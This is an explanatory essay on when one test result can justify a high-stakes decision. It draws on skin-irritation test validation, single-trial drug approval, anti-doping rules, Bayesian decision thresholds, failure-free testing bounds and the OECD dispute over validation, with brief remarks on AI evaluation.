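# Criteria for relying on a single test in a high-stakes decision

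## What it means for one test to be enough

Relying on a single test means deciding based on its result without waiting for other kinds of evidence. When a wrong answer could put a harmful product on sale or end a career, regulators and tribunals commonly expect three things before they do this: someone has validated the test, different laboratories get the same result with it, and a body with authority has accepted it.

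One test may be enough to decide how a chemical is labelled for skin irritation. Manufacturers need to know whether a chemical irritates skin to assign its hazard class, and laboratories have typically tested this on animals. *In Vitro Skin Irritation* (2021), a standard test procedure from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a replacement. A technician puts the chemical on a small piece of artificial skin grown from human cells, washes it off after 15 to 60 minutes, and leaves the tissue for about 42 hours. The technician then adds a dye that living cells turn blue, and the strength of the blue shows how many cells survived. If survival is 50% or less of that in tissue treated only with water or saline, the chemical counts as an irritant. Above 50%, it may go without a classification, at least in countries that do not use an optional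 class for mild irritants. In those countries the method can serve as a "stand-alone replacement test", meaning that the manufacturer needs no animal study or second method.

### One run, one method, one study

"A single test" can mean three different things, and the skin test already contains two of them.

A run of the skin test uses at least three pieces of tissue. One run should be enough when the result is clear. If average survival is between 45% and 55%, or the pieces of tissue disagree, the OECD advises the laboratory to consider a second run, and a third if the first two conflict. Whether the decision rests on one run or three, it rests on one test method, a fixed procedure with the same kind of tissue, the same dye and the same cut-off. Extra runs help with a borderline reading, but they can't correct the result for a chemical that the method gets wrong every time.

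For drug regulators, a single test means one study of a product. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026), two officials of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), announced that the agency would by default ask for one adequate and well-controlled trial of a new drug, where it had historically relied on two. Such a trial has its own patients, control group and chosen outcome, and may include many measurements. The new default also requires confirmatory evidence, meaning evidence of another kind that supports the main result, such as research on how the drug works, animal models or data on drugs of the same class, although the FDA also lets a second trial count. The trial is therefore a single study but not a stand-alone test, which would need no second kind of evidence.

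### Sufficient, necessary and conclusive

A result is *sufficient* for a decision if the decision-maker may act on it alone. It is *necessary* if the decision-maker may not act without it. It is *conclusive* if no other evidence could overturn what it establishes.

Anti-doping rules allow a test to prove a violation without evidence that the athlete meant to take a prohibited substance or was even careless. Officials divide each sample into two parts, A and B. Under the World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), there is "sufficient proof" of a violation if a laboratory finds a prohibited substance in the A sample and the athlete waives analysis of the B sample. If a laboratory does analyse the B sample, the result must confirm the A finding.

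An anti-doping organisation can charge an athlete with *using* a prohibited substance without the laboratory finding, based on an admission, witness statements, documents or a profile of the athlete's samples over time.

The finding is not conclusive either. Under New Zealand's rules, set out in the Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 3*, hearing panels must presume that an accredited laboratory followed the international standard for laboratories. The athlete can rebut this by showing, on the balance of probability, that the laboratory departed from the standard in a way that could reasonably have caused the finding. The Commission must then prove that the departure did not cause it. An athlete who first notifies WADA may also contest the scientific validity of the method. Facts that a court has established in a decision no longer under appeal are much closer to conclusive. The same article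 makes them "irrebuttable evidence" against the athlete, unless the athlete shows that the court violated natural justice.

Even an unchallenged finding establishes only the violation. WADA has panels consider the athlete's degree of fault later, when they set the consequences. A test can therefore be "sufficient" only for a particular decision. Whether it is sufficient also depends on the decision threshold, the probability a claim must reach before acting on it is better than not acting. New Zealand's panels must reach "comfortable satisfaction", a standard between the balance of probability and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

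### The jobs a test can have

Toxicologists have settled terms for tests that are enough on their own and tests that are not. One is "definitive test", which means the same as a stand-alone test. The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance of New or Updated Test Methods* (2005) defines it as a test that yields enough data to determine a substance's hazard, or lack of hazard, without further testing.

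A screening test is usually quick and simple, and its main use is to decide what to test next. According to the OECD, a positive screening result may be enough to put a substance in the highest hazard class, but a negative one usually needs further evidence before anyone can treat the substance as safe.

A confirmatory test checks a first result. In sport, this means repeating the analysis on the B sample, another part of the same specimen, which can expose a mix-up or contamination in the first sample. A laboratory can also use a different technique aimed at the same biology, which toxicologists call an orthogonal assay. This may expose a fault in the method as well.

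A battery is a set of tests that a laboratory runs at about the same time, each measuring a different part of a complicated effect such as skin allergy. The OECD's *Report on the WNT Workshop how to prepare the Test Guidelines Programme* (2023), which records a meeting of the national coordinators who oversee the test guidelines, lists three existing guidelines for skin allergy whose methods are not sufficient on their own. From experience, the coordinators expected that new laboratory methods would not often be enough to answer a regulator's question without other methods.

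### False clearance and false alarm

A decision that rests on one test can go wrong in two ways. A *false clearance* lets through something that should have been stopped, and a *false alarm* stops something that should have been let through. These errors are usually called "false positives" and "false negatives", but which error each term refers to depends on what the tester was looking for, and that varies between fields.

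A false positive in a doping test is a false alarm, because it accuses a clean athlete. In a drug trial, a false positive is a finding that a useless drug works, and a regulator who acts on it makes a false clearance. Prasad and Makary use "false positive" in this second sense when they put the chance that one trial of an inert substance will favour it at 250 in 10,000. Anyone who carries the sporting sense into medicine will be wrong about whom a false positive harms. A stricter standard for positive results protects the person being tested in sport, whereas in drug approval it protects patients from worthless treatments but causes some good drugs to fail.

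The word "positive" can cause confusion even within AI testing. If evaluators are looking for a dangerous ability, a positive result is bad news and a false positive is a false alarm. If they are looking for good behaviour, a positive result is a pass and a false positive clears a system that should have failed.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Two proportions describe how often a test makes each kind of error. For a hazard test, *sensitivity* is the share of hazardous items it flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless items it clears.

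The skin test again gives usable numbers, this time discouraging ones. The OECD reports a comparison of laboratory and animal results for 65 agrochemical formulations, the mixtures that farmers spray on crops. It gives the results as percentages, from which these counts follow by arithmetic:

| Result of the artificial-skin test | Irritant in animals | Not irritant in animals |
|---|---|---|
| Irritant | 11 | 16 (false alarms) |
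| Not irritant | 14 (false clearances) | 24 |
| Total | 25 | 40 |

The test flagged 11 of the 25 irritants, a sensitivity of 44%, and cleared 24 of the 40 harmless products, a specificity of 60%. Every method in the guideline had achieved at least 80% sensitivity and 70% specificity in its own assessment, which here would have meant flagging 20 irritants and clearing 28 harmless products. Twenty-five irritants is a small sample, but chance is a poor explanation for the shortfall in sensitivity, because a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 27% to 63%, entirely below the 80% minimum.

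The test is positive 44% of the time for irritants and 40% of the time for harmless formulations. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is how many times as probable that result is if the claim is true as if it is false. Here it is 1.1 (44% divided by 40%), which is so close to 1 that a positive result gives almost no information about whether a formulation is an irritant.

The errors in the table are disagreements with the animal test, which is also an imperfect guide to human skin. The less someone trusts the animal test, the less sure they can be that all 14 false clearances were really false.

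Overall accuracy, the share of all 65 formulations on which the two tests agreed, is 54%. A laboratory that called every formulation harmless without testing any would have scored 62% (40 of 65) while missing every irritant. The OECD cautions that accuracy in this sense depends heavily on how common positives are among the items tested, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether to rely on a single test. Sensitivity and specificity account for missed irritants and false alarms separately.

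They suit some uses better than others, though. Participants in the OECD workshop argued that target values for the two measures no longer fit a method that tracks one mechanism and contributes to a battery. Unlike a stand-alone test, such a method is not expected to predict the whole outcome by itself.

### Three conditions, three questions

Validation means showing that a test method is relevant and reliable for a stated purpose. It differs from reproducibility and acceptance in that it establishes whether the method measures the right thing. Reproducibility means that different laboratories get close results when they run the same test on the same material. Acceptance is a decision by a body with authority about who may rely on the method's results and for what purpose.

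The OECD treats reproducibility as one part of validation, but there is good reason to look at it separately, because ten laboratories can agree on a wrong answer. Regulatory acceptance can also go further than the evidence supports. Kolle, van Ravenzwaay and Landsiedel (2017), in *Regulatory accepted but out of domain*, pointed out that regulators had accepted several laboratory methods for skin irritation and corrosion, but most of the guidelines for such methods did not state whether they applied to agrochemical formulations. A manufacturer could have followed an official procedure exactly on a product for which nobody had shown that it worked. The 2021 guideline now includes a warning about this.

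### Whether the method or the product is on trial

Toxicologists validate a method by running it on reference chemicals whose effects they already know. The main validation study for the skin test used 58 chemicals. Once the method has passed, a manufacturer can use it to learn about a new chemical.

Doctors and statisticians understand the randomised trial well as a general method, so the open question in a drug trial is mainly whether the drug works. The method still matters, because each trial needs fresh choices of control group, outcome and statistical plan. Prasad and Makary, defending the one-trial default, argue that even four trials may lead to a wrong conclusion if the control group is substandard or the outcome measure is dubious.

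An AI evaluation, which is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, often tests the method as well as the system, because the system is new and the tasks may be nearly as new. Evaluators run the system through a harness, which is the software, tools and settings that connect it to the tasks. If a model fails a set of hacking tasks, it may lack the skill, the harness may have lacked a tool the model needed, or the tasks may have little in common with the attacks that worry the decision-maker. A toxicologist with a surprising result can check the test against the reference chemicals, and a drug regulator can draw on long experience of randomised trials. An evaluator with no equivalent of either cannot tell from the score which explanation is right.

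## How much a single result can prove

How sure a test result makes a decision-maker depends on the test's error rates and on what they knew beforehand. Whether that is sure enough to act on depends on how serious the consequences of each kind of mistake would be.

### The decision threshold

Suppose an official must either clear an item or stop it. Clearing an unsafe item causes a loss L. Stopping a safe one causes a loss B, the benefit people would have had from it. If p is the probability that the item is safe, clearing it carries an expected loss of (1 − p) × L, and stopping it carries an expected loss of p × B. Clearing is the better choice when

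(1 − p) × L < p × B, which rearranges to p > L / (L + B).

The decision threshold is L / (L + B), where L is the harm from a false clearance and B is the harm from a false alarm. It is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 99% if a false clearance is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Only the ratio of L to B matters, so the official has to decide how many safe items they would stop to keep out one unsafe one, but doesn't have to put a price on a death or a delayed product.

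Any standard of proof short of certainty accepts some wrongful findings, so a disciplinary panel that applies "comfortable satisfaction" is in effect weighing the punishment of innocent athletes against other harms. It does this without stating how much weight it gives each, even if it would refuse to make such a comparison openly.

### From a pass to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a claim is true after a result comes in. It is simplest in odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

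odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

If 80% of the items in a batch are safe, the odds that an item is safe are 4 to 1 before testing. If safe items pass the test 95% of the time and unsafe ones pass 5% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 19. A pass therefore raises the odds of safety to 4 × 19, or 76 to 1, a probability of 98.7%. Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 items, 760 of the 800 safe ones and 10 of the 200 unsafe ones pass, so 10 of the 770 items that pass are unsafe.

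If a false clearance is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the official needs odds of 99 to 1 that the item is safe before clearing it, and a pass doesn't provide them. The official should stop the item whether it passes or fails, so this test can't change the decision on its own, even though it seems accurate.

If only 2% of unsafe items pass, the likelihood ratio rises to 47.5 and the odds that a passing item is safe rise to 190 to 1, a probability of 99.5%, which is enough. Reducing false alarms would have helped much less. If every safe item passed but 5% of unsafe items still passed, the odds would be only 80 to 1.

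An official who is unsure of the starting probability can work backwards from the required odds of 99 to 1. With the original test, a pass reaches those odds only if the item was already at least about 84% likely to be safe (odds of 99/19). If it was already more than 99.95% likely to be safe, even a failed test would leave it above the threshold. The test can change the decision only between those two figures. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived similar limits for the probability of disease, with doctors withholding treatment below the lower limit and treating above the upper one, in both cases without testing. The medical version also counts the risk of the test, which narrows the range in which testing is worthwhile.

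The table shows how much the starting probability matters.

| Probability of safety before the test | Odds after a pass, if 5% of unsafe items pass | Odds after a pass, if 2% of unsafe items pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 to 1 (95.0%) | 47.5 to 1 (97.9%) |
| 80% | 76 to 1 (98.7%) | 190 to 1 (99.5%) |
| 95% | 361 to 1 (99.7%) | 902.5 to 1 (99.9%) |

If a false clearance is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, every pass in the table is enough to justify clearance. If it is 99 times as bad, half of the passes are enough, and at 999 times, none are. Whether a pass is enough therefore depends on how likely safety was before the test and on how much worse a false clearance would be than a false alarm.

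A low starting probability can outweigh a positive result from an excellent test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes the case of Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme. About 13,000 babies before her had correctly tested negative. Winkler, Smith and Fryback used those results and advice from medical experts to estimate that a healthy baby had a 1 in 14,000 chance of testing positive. The test detected 99.9% of real cases, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result was about 14,000. But the disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000. Among 250,000 newborns, one baby with the disorder and about 18 healthy babies would test positive, so Casey's chance of having the disorder was 5.3%.

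### What a run without failures can show

The worked example assumes the test's error rates are known. In many cases, the question is how often the item itself fails, and the evidence is a series of trials in which it never failed.

If a system fails in a fraction f of its uses, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, since a system with a higher rate would complete n trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. About 300 trials without a failure are therefore needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to support a claim that it is below 1 in 10,000.

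When none of n patients has had a complication, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence bound on the risk at 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. It works well for more than about 30 cases. Winkler and colleagues apply it to an imagined new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up on medical scans. None of the first 167 patients has a serious reaction, so the bound is 1.8%. The old agent causes serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, so the new one could still be twelve times as dangerous. Lowering the bound to 0.15% would take 2,000 patients without a serious reaction.

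The 95% is not the probability that the failure rate lies below the bound. Suppose a system either never fails or fails in 1% of uses. Getting 300 clean trials is certain in the first case and has about a 5% chance in the second, so the likelihood ratio is about 20, nearly the same as in the worked example. If the starting probability that the system never fails is 80%, the clean trials raise the odds to about 80 to 1, again short of 99 to 1. The official would need about 320 clean trials to reach that threshold.

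The upper bound isn't always the cautious figure, either. If Casey's doctors had applied the 3/n rule to the 13,000 healthy babies, they would have assumed a higher rate of false positives and put her chance of having the disorder at just under 2%. For a family deciding whether to treat a sick child, underestimating that chance is the more dangerous error.

### Aircraft software and test driving

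Civil airliners must usually have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This requirement formally excludes software faults, an exemption that Littlewood and Strigini considered unreasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). The requirement is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

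Littlewood and Strigini asked what testing could show about software held to this standard. For an observer with no prior belief about the failure rate, they found that a program with t₀ clean hours behind it will run for another t hours with probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing in the next 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

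Stronger prior beliefs would shorten the test, but most of the assurance would then come from the beliefs. Someone who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000 must more or less believe in that outcome before the test begins. A good track record doesn't justify that much confidence. If a method of writing software has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and the observer had no opinion of it before, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes in ten uses.

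Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long a tester would wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. The answer was 10 billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still be 114 years. Faster testing can help if the system is slow in normal use. A system that normally receives one input a month could process 1.1 million years' worth of inputs in 16 days if each took a tenth of a second. A flight-control system already takes about ten inputs a second, so faster testing would save little time.

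British nuclear guidelines of the period avoided the problem by limiting the reliability that a safety analysis could claim for critical software. Littlewood and Strigini report that an analysis could never assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands, a level that about 30,000 trials without a failure could support. Separate safety systems had to provide the rest of the protection. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, later recommended statistical testing even for its most demanding level, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

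Cars face a less demanding standard, because human drivers have plenty of accidents. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to match or beat the American record:

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
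|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, from a run with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The failure rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate 20% better than that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

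The 275 million miles come from applying the 3/n rule to deaths. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and more than 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. A larger fleet would cover the same distance sooner. By 2015, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles without a death. Under the same rule, that record could not rule out a death rate about 200 times that of human drivers.

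Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, gave a much lower figure, arguing that a few million miles were typically enough to validate a "Vision Zero" target for fatal crashes, although Sweden, where such crashes are already rare, would need 1.9 billion. By Kalra and Paddock's reasoning, a few million miles without a death would not be enough, because even 10 million would be consistent with a rate as high as 30 deaths per 100 million miles. Young must therefore have been answering a different question or using more than a count of deaths. The Swedish figure fits Kalra and Paddock's argument, since it takes more miles to show that a car matches a safer benchmark.

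### Where the count goes wrong

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent. If 300 trials consist of 30 tasks repeated ten times each, and the system always responds to a task in the same way, there are only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 10% instead of 1%. Red-teamers, who attack an AI system to find its weaknesses, face this problem when they reword one attack many times.

The rule also holds only if test conditions match those in use. Suppose one kind of difficult input makes up 1 in 1,000 trials but 1 in 10 real uses. A clean run of 30,000 trials contains only about 30 of these inputs, so the system could still fail on up to 10% of such inputs. Its failure rate in use would then be about 1%, a hundred times the bound of 1 in 10,000 the tester would report. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at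 another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one setting to another.

The system must also stay the same. If it fails and an engineer repairs it, the repair may introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failure can show that it did not. Later repairs tend to improve reliability less, because testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first. In data on some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

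Finally, the 3/n bound holds only if the tester notices every failure. If the tester notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. More trials reduce the bound, but the tester can't tell from a clean record how many failures went unnoticed.

### Whether the test would have caught the fault

Some results look like evidence only because nobody looked hard for a problem. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has built a theory of evidence around this worry. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) argues that data support a claim only if the claim agrees with the data and would very probably not have passed the test so well if it were false. A claim that meets both requirements has passed a *severe* test.

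In the worked example, 95% of unsafe items fail, so the test seems reasonably severe. The likelihood ratio already reflects that figure, but Mayo's requirement adds something when the official looks at how the developer obtained the pass and which faults the test could have found.

Suppose a developer runs the test 20 times and reports only a pass. If the runs are independent, an unsafe item has a 64% chance of passing at least once. An official who doesn't know about the other runs will calculate odds of 76 to 1 that the item is safe. The correct likelihood ratio is about 1.6, which gives odds of about 6 to 1.

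A Bayesian can reply that the official used the wrong probability. The evidence was "at least one pass in 20 attempts", and Bayes' rule gives the right answer for that. This reply deals with the hidden runs if the official learns about them. It doesn't end the dispute, because Mayo mainly objects to a method that compares only how probable the observed data are under two hypotheses. Its defenders accept that, if all the data are available, the comparison is the same whether the experimenter fixed the sample size in advance or kept collecting data until the result looked good. Mayo thinks the stopping rule matters because it changes how often the procedure would mislead. Under either theory, a regulator should find out how many tests the developer ran and when they decided to stop.

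Mayo's other concern is that a claim can do well against one alternative while others go untested. In a case she discusses, a single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, and so strongly favours the rival hypothesis that 90% are white. But it does almost nothing to rule out that only 30% are.

The label "unsafe" can hide the same problem. Suppose that, of the 200 unsafe items in the worked example, 190 have a common fault that the test always catches and 10 have a rare fault that it never catches. The false-clearance rate is still 5%, and an item that passes still has a 98.7% chance of being safe. But every unsafe item that passes has the rare fault, so a pass raises the probability of that fault from 1% to 1.3%. If the rare fault is the one that kills people, the official should ask how often the test detects that fault.

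But severity can't replace the probability calculation. Casey's positive result easily met Mayo's second requirement, since only one healthy baby in 14,000 would test positive, yet she still probably didn't have the disorder. Mayo intends severity to measure how well a claim has been tested, not how probable it is, and a family deciding on treatment needs to know the probability.

### The assumptions behind the result

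The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued that a physicist "can never subject an isolated hypothesis to experimental test", only a whole group of hypotheses (quoted in *Five Duhemian Theses*, 1975). If the prediction fails, at least one hypothesis in the group is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which.

In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (English translation 1954), Duhem thought that testing followed simpler rules in sciences that had not yet adopted mathematical theory. Few modern tests are exempt from his argument for that reason. A doping laboratory that reports a banned substance relies on the chemistry behind its instruments and on the bottle being correctly labelled.

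Taken too far, the argument would let anyone dismiss any unwelcome result by blaming the equipment. Grünbaum replied in *The Duhemian Argument* that logic alone doesn't guarantee that changing the surrounding assumptions can always save a hypothesis. Some of those assumptions can also be checked separately, for example by testing the B sample when an athlete blames a mix-up.

Duhem was mostly concerned with failed predictions, but a pass also depends on background assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini describe how to include these in the calculation by estimating the probability that an assumption holds and assuming the worst if it does not. In the worked example, only 2% of unsafe items pass the better test. If there is also a 2% chance that the instrument is broken and passes everything, unsafe items pass nearly 4% of the time. The odds that an item is safe after a pass then drop from 190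 to 1 to about 96 to 1, just below the 99 to 1 the official needs.

Even if a test makes no errors when working properly, the chance that the instrument is broken limits how much a pass can prove. If there is a 2% chance that the instrument is broken and passes everything, the likelihood ratio of a pass can't exceed 50, so an item that started with an 80% chance of being safe can't exceed odds of 200 to 1. If a false clearance were 999 times as bad as a false alarm, clearing the item would require odds of at least 999 to 1. No pass on that instrument would be enough, and repeating the test on it would not help. The official would first need evidence that the instrument works, such as results from items already known to be unsafe.

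## Scientific validation of a test

Toxicologists have a formal procedure for checking a test method against known chemicals, which must establish both relevance and reliability. Guidance Document 34, published by the OECD in 2005, defines relevance as the extent to which the method measures or predicts the effect of interest. Reliability is the extent to which laboratories get the same results when they repeat the same protocol over time. A reliable test can still lack relevance. For example, a test could give the same results in every laboratory without predicting whether a chemical irritates skin.

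Validation of a test applies only to a particular purpose, population and set of conditions, which make up its context of use. Outside that context, the test's error rates may be quite different, as they were for the artificial-skin test on agrochemical formulations.

### The steps of a validation study

ICCVAM, a committee of US federal agencies that assesses alternatives to animal testing, published its validation criteria in 1997. The OECD's criteria are nearly the same.

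The developer first states what the method is for. This statement has to explain how the measurement relates to the harm of concern and name the substances the method doesn't work for.

Next, the developer fixes the protocol, including the rule that turns a reading into a positive or negative result, such as the 50% cut-off in the skin test. A developer who chose the cut-off after seeing the data could pick whichever one gave the fewest errors, and the published error rates would be too low. For the same reason, the OECD wants the statistical methods and the acceptable amount of disagreement between laboratories chosen in advance. Developers make adjustments earlier, in a cheaper phase called prevalidation. The OECD warns that a test that performs well in the developer's own laboratory, or on a narrow range of chemicals, may do worse in the full study.

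The study's managers then choose reference chemicals with known effects, replace their names with codes and send them to the laboratories. Without the codes, a technician who knew that a sample was a strong irritant might interpret a doubtful result as irritation. Hiding the names makes it harder to handle poisonous samples safely, so laboratories can treat every sample as if it were as toxic as the worst one in the set. Where that won't work, the OECD suggests giving them a sealed envelope of safety information for each sample, to be opened only in an emergency. At the end of the study, each laboratory returns all its envelopes and explains in writing why it opened any of them.

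ICCVAM requires both harmful and harmless substances among the reference chemicals, and the OECD wants the harmful ones to range from strong to weak. It also advises managers to avoid chemicals whose hazard is obvious without a biological test, such as those that corrode skin because they are extremely acidic or alkaline. Almost any test would appear accurate if most of the reference chemicals were strong acids.

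If a new method is meant to replace an old one, analysts compare the two methods' results on the same chemicals. The OECD asks for data at least as useful as the old test's and a comparable or better level of protection. Results from people would be a better standard than results from animals, but they are scarce and skewed toward harmful substances. Poisonings and workplace accidents leave few records of harmless ones, so they can't show how often a test raises a false alarm.

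Finally, the sponsor opens the full data set to independent reviewers. ICCVAM wants these reviewers to be experts with no financial or other stake in the result. If they saw only a summary, they couldn't tell whether the sponsor had dropped a laboratory with bad results. As a general rule, the OECD expects the analysis to include data from every participating laboratory. The protocol must also be public so an outside laboratory can repeat the work.

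How much assurance a method needs depends on its purpose. A stand-alone test needs the most, because no later test will catch its errors. However, the OECD acknowledges that its test guidelines are largely based on older methods that regulators accepted after years of routine use, without formal validation by present standards.

### What a set of reference items can establish

Suppose a regulator wants a study to show, with 95% confidence, that a test clears fewer than 5% of unsafe items. By the 3/n rule, the study needs about 60 reference items known to be unsafe. The exact number is 59 if the test catches them all, because a test that clears 5% of unsafe items has a 5.1% chance of catching all of 58 and a 4.8% chance of catching all of 59. If the test clears one of the unsafe items, the study needs 93, and if it clears two, the study needs 124.

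Harmless items don't count towards the 59, because they can reveal only false alarms. The regulator would need at least 118 items to get the same assurance about both kinds of error. The main validation study for the skin test used 58 chemicals, so it would have been one short of the 59 even if every chemical had been an irritant and the test had caught them all.

Toxicologists usually ask for less. The 80% minimum sensitivity for skin tests allows a test to clear 20% of irritants, and detecting 14 out of 14 irritants would be enough evidence that a test meets it. That may be reasonable when the harm is a rash, but a stand-alone test that clears one in five hazardous products would be hard to defend if the harm were more serious.

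The reference items should also be a random sample of the unsafe items that the test will be used on, but real reference sets are far from random. The OECD advises managers to choose chemicals that are pure, stable, commercially available and, ideally, unequivocal in the reference test. Chemicals with borderline effects tend to have conflicting results on record, so they are likely to be left out, even though a new test is most likely to get them wrong. Products on sale are often mixtures rather than pure chemicals, and the skin test's poor results on agrochemical formulations give some idea of how much the choice of items can matter.

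A developer can make a method look better than it is by testing it on the chemicals used to design it. The OECD guards against this when someone proposes a close copy of an accepted method. The copy must do well on a fixed list of reference chemicals, and any chemicals the developer adds must not have been used to develop it.

### When the reference standard is wrong

If the reference standard is itself wrong about some items, a validation study will mark a better test down for being right.

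Suppose 200 of 1,000 chemicals are hazardous to people, and an animal test correctly classifies 90% of the hazardous ones and 90% of the harmless ones. It will label 260 chemicals hazardous, 180 correctly and 80 by mistake. A perfect new test would flag only 180 of those 260, so its sensitivity measured against the animal test would be 69%. It would fail an 80% minimum because the 80 harmless chemicals it correctly cleared would be counted as errors.

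Comparison with the animal test can also overrate a new test. If the new test copied every error of the animal test, it would score 100% on both sensitivity and specificity but still pass 20 hazardous chemicals as safe. This is shared error, a fault that makes two tests go wrong on the same cases. Comparing the two tests can't detect shared error, however many chemicals are compared.

Van der Zalm, Barroso and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for establishing scientific confidence in new approach methodologies*, complained that regulators had often assumed animal tests were reproducible and relevant to humans without demonstrating either. They proposed using the animal test's variability to set the standard for its replacement. If two runs of an animal test agree on only 80% of chemicals, it makes little sense to demand that a new method agree with it on 95%. This approach accounts for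 random error in the animal test, but not for differences between rats and people. Repeating the test won't reveal those differences, so toxicologists need human data or a good understanding of the biology to find them.

### The dispute over Guidance Document 34

The OECD is now revising the guidance, partly because toxicologists are moving to "new approach methodologies", such as cell cultures and computer models. These methods often measure one biological mechanism instead of a whole animal's reaction, and may have no direct equivalent among the animal tests.

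Critics complain mainly that validation takes too long. Kovatch (2024), in *Updates to OECD Guidance Document 34 on Validation of new and updated Test Methods*, estimated how long each stage takes between a promising method and an approved OECD guideline. The stages add up to about three to eight years if they follow one another. Critics put much of the blame on ring trials, in which several laboratories test the same coded chemicals. Barroso (2023), in *The future of validation*, called them the slowest and most expensive part of a validation study. The OECD observes in *Resources for the validation of testing methods for chemicals* that few academics want the work, since repeating an experiment many times does little for a career.

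Van der Zalm and colleagues accept the 2005 principles but argue that practice became rigid even though the guidance allowed flexibility. The guidance partly supports this view, because it lets a method go to independent assessment without a formal ring trial if earlier data and an understanding of the mechanism are strong enough. ICCVAM moved in the same direction in *Validation, Qualification, and Regulatory Acceptance of NAMs* (2024), which retired its 1997 report and advised against treating confidence in a method as a permanent status earned by completing a ring trial. The committee wants the context of use to determine how much evidence a method needs.

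Defenders of ring trials fear that without them, regulators will rely on methods that work in only one laboratory. Jacobs, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding a reproducibility crisis in regulatory toxicology*, argued that the trials reveal faults nobody would otherwise notice, including differences between plastic dishes that one company sold in different regions. They also doubted that ring trials cause most of the delay in adopting tests. Laboratories finished the experiments for a test on fish gill cells in under two years, but the OECD took another five to adopt it. A ring trial of a skin-allergy test took less than a year and ended in 2010, but the OECD didn't adopt the test until 2015.

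These examples weaken the case for dropping ring trials to save time. They don't address the complaint about comparison with animals, and Jacobs and colleagues mostly agree that the assessment of relevance needs to change. The critics also accept that reproducibility matters, and Barroso called it essential. The two sides still disagree about how many laboratories and chemicals are needed to demonstrate it. For a stand-alone test, the defenders seem to have the better argument, because a regulator who relies on one method has no other evidence to fall back on if a laboratory runs it badly. A method that supplies one piece of evidence among several can probably be validated with fewer laboratories and chemicals.

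The revision of OECD Guidance Document 34 began in 2023. One of its main proposals is that a method would have to meet a set of readiness criteria before anyone paid for a large study. *International harmonization of test method validation* (Harrill, 2025) illustrates the need with a US study of a cell test for oestrogen-like chemicals. The study cost more than $4 million, compared with $300,000 to $500,000 for a typical validation study, and failed because a fairly minor difference in procedure kept the laboratories from reproducing each other's results. The draft process that Harrill describes still requires a method to work in at least two laboratories. The new text was expected in 2027, according to the organisers of ESTIV's 2026 congress session *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods and defined approaches*.

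### Validating an interpretation

If agreement with an animal test doesn't settle whether a method is relevant, toxicologists need another way to show relevance. Psychologists have long had the same problem, because they have no group of people whose true level of anxiety or intelligence is already known. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposed testing the predictions that follow from a theory of the trait. If a questionnaire measures anxiety, scores should rise before surgery and fall after successful treatment, and they shouldn't depend much on vocabulary. This is another case of Duhem's problem, because a failed prediction may mean that the questionnaire is bad or that the theory is wrong.

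*Validity* (Messick, 1989) treats validity as a judgement about the conclusions and actions that people base on a score. A score can mislead if the test leaves out part of what it should measure or also measures something else. A mathematics exam made up of long written problems may do both by omitting geometry and penalising weak readers.

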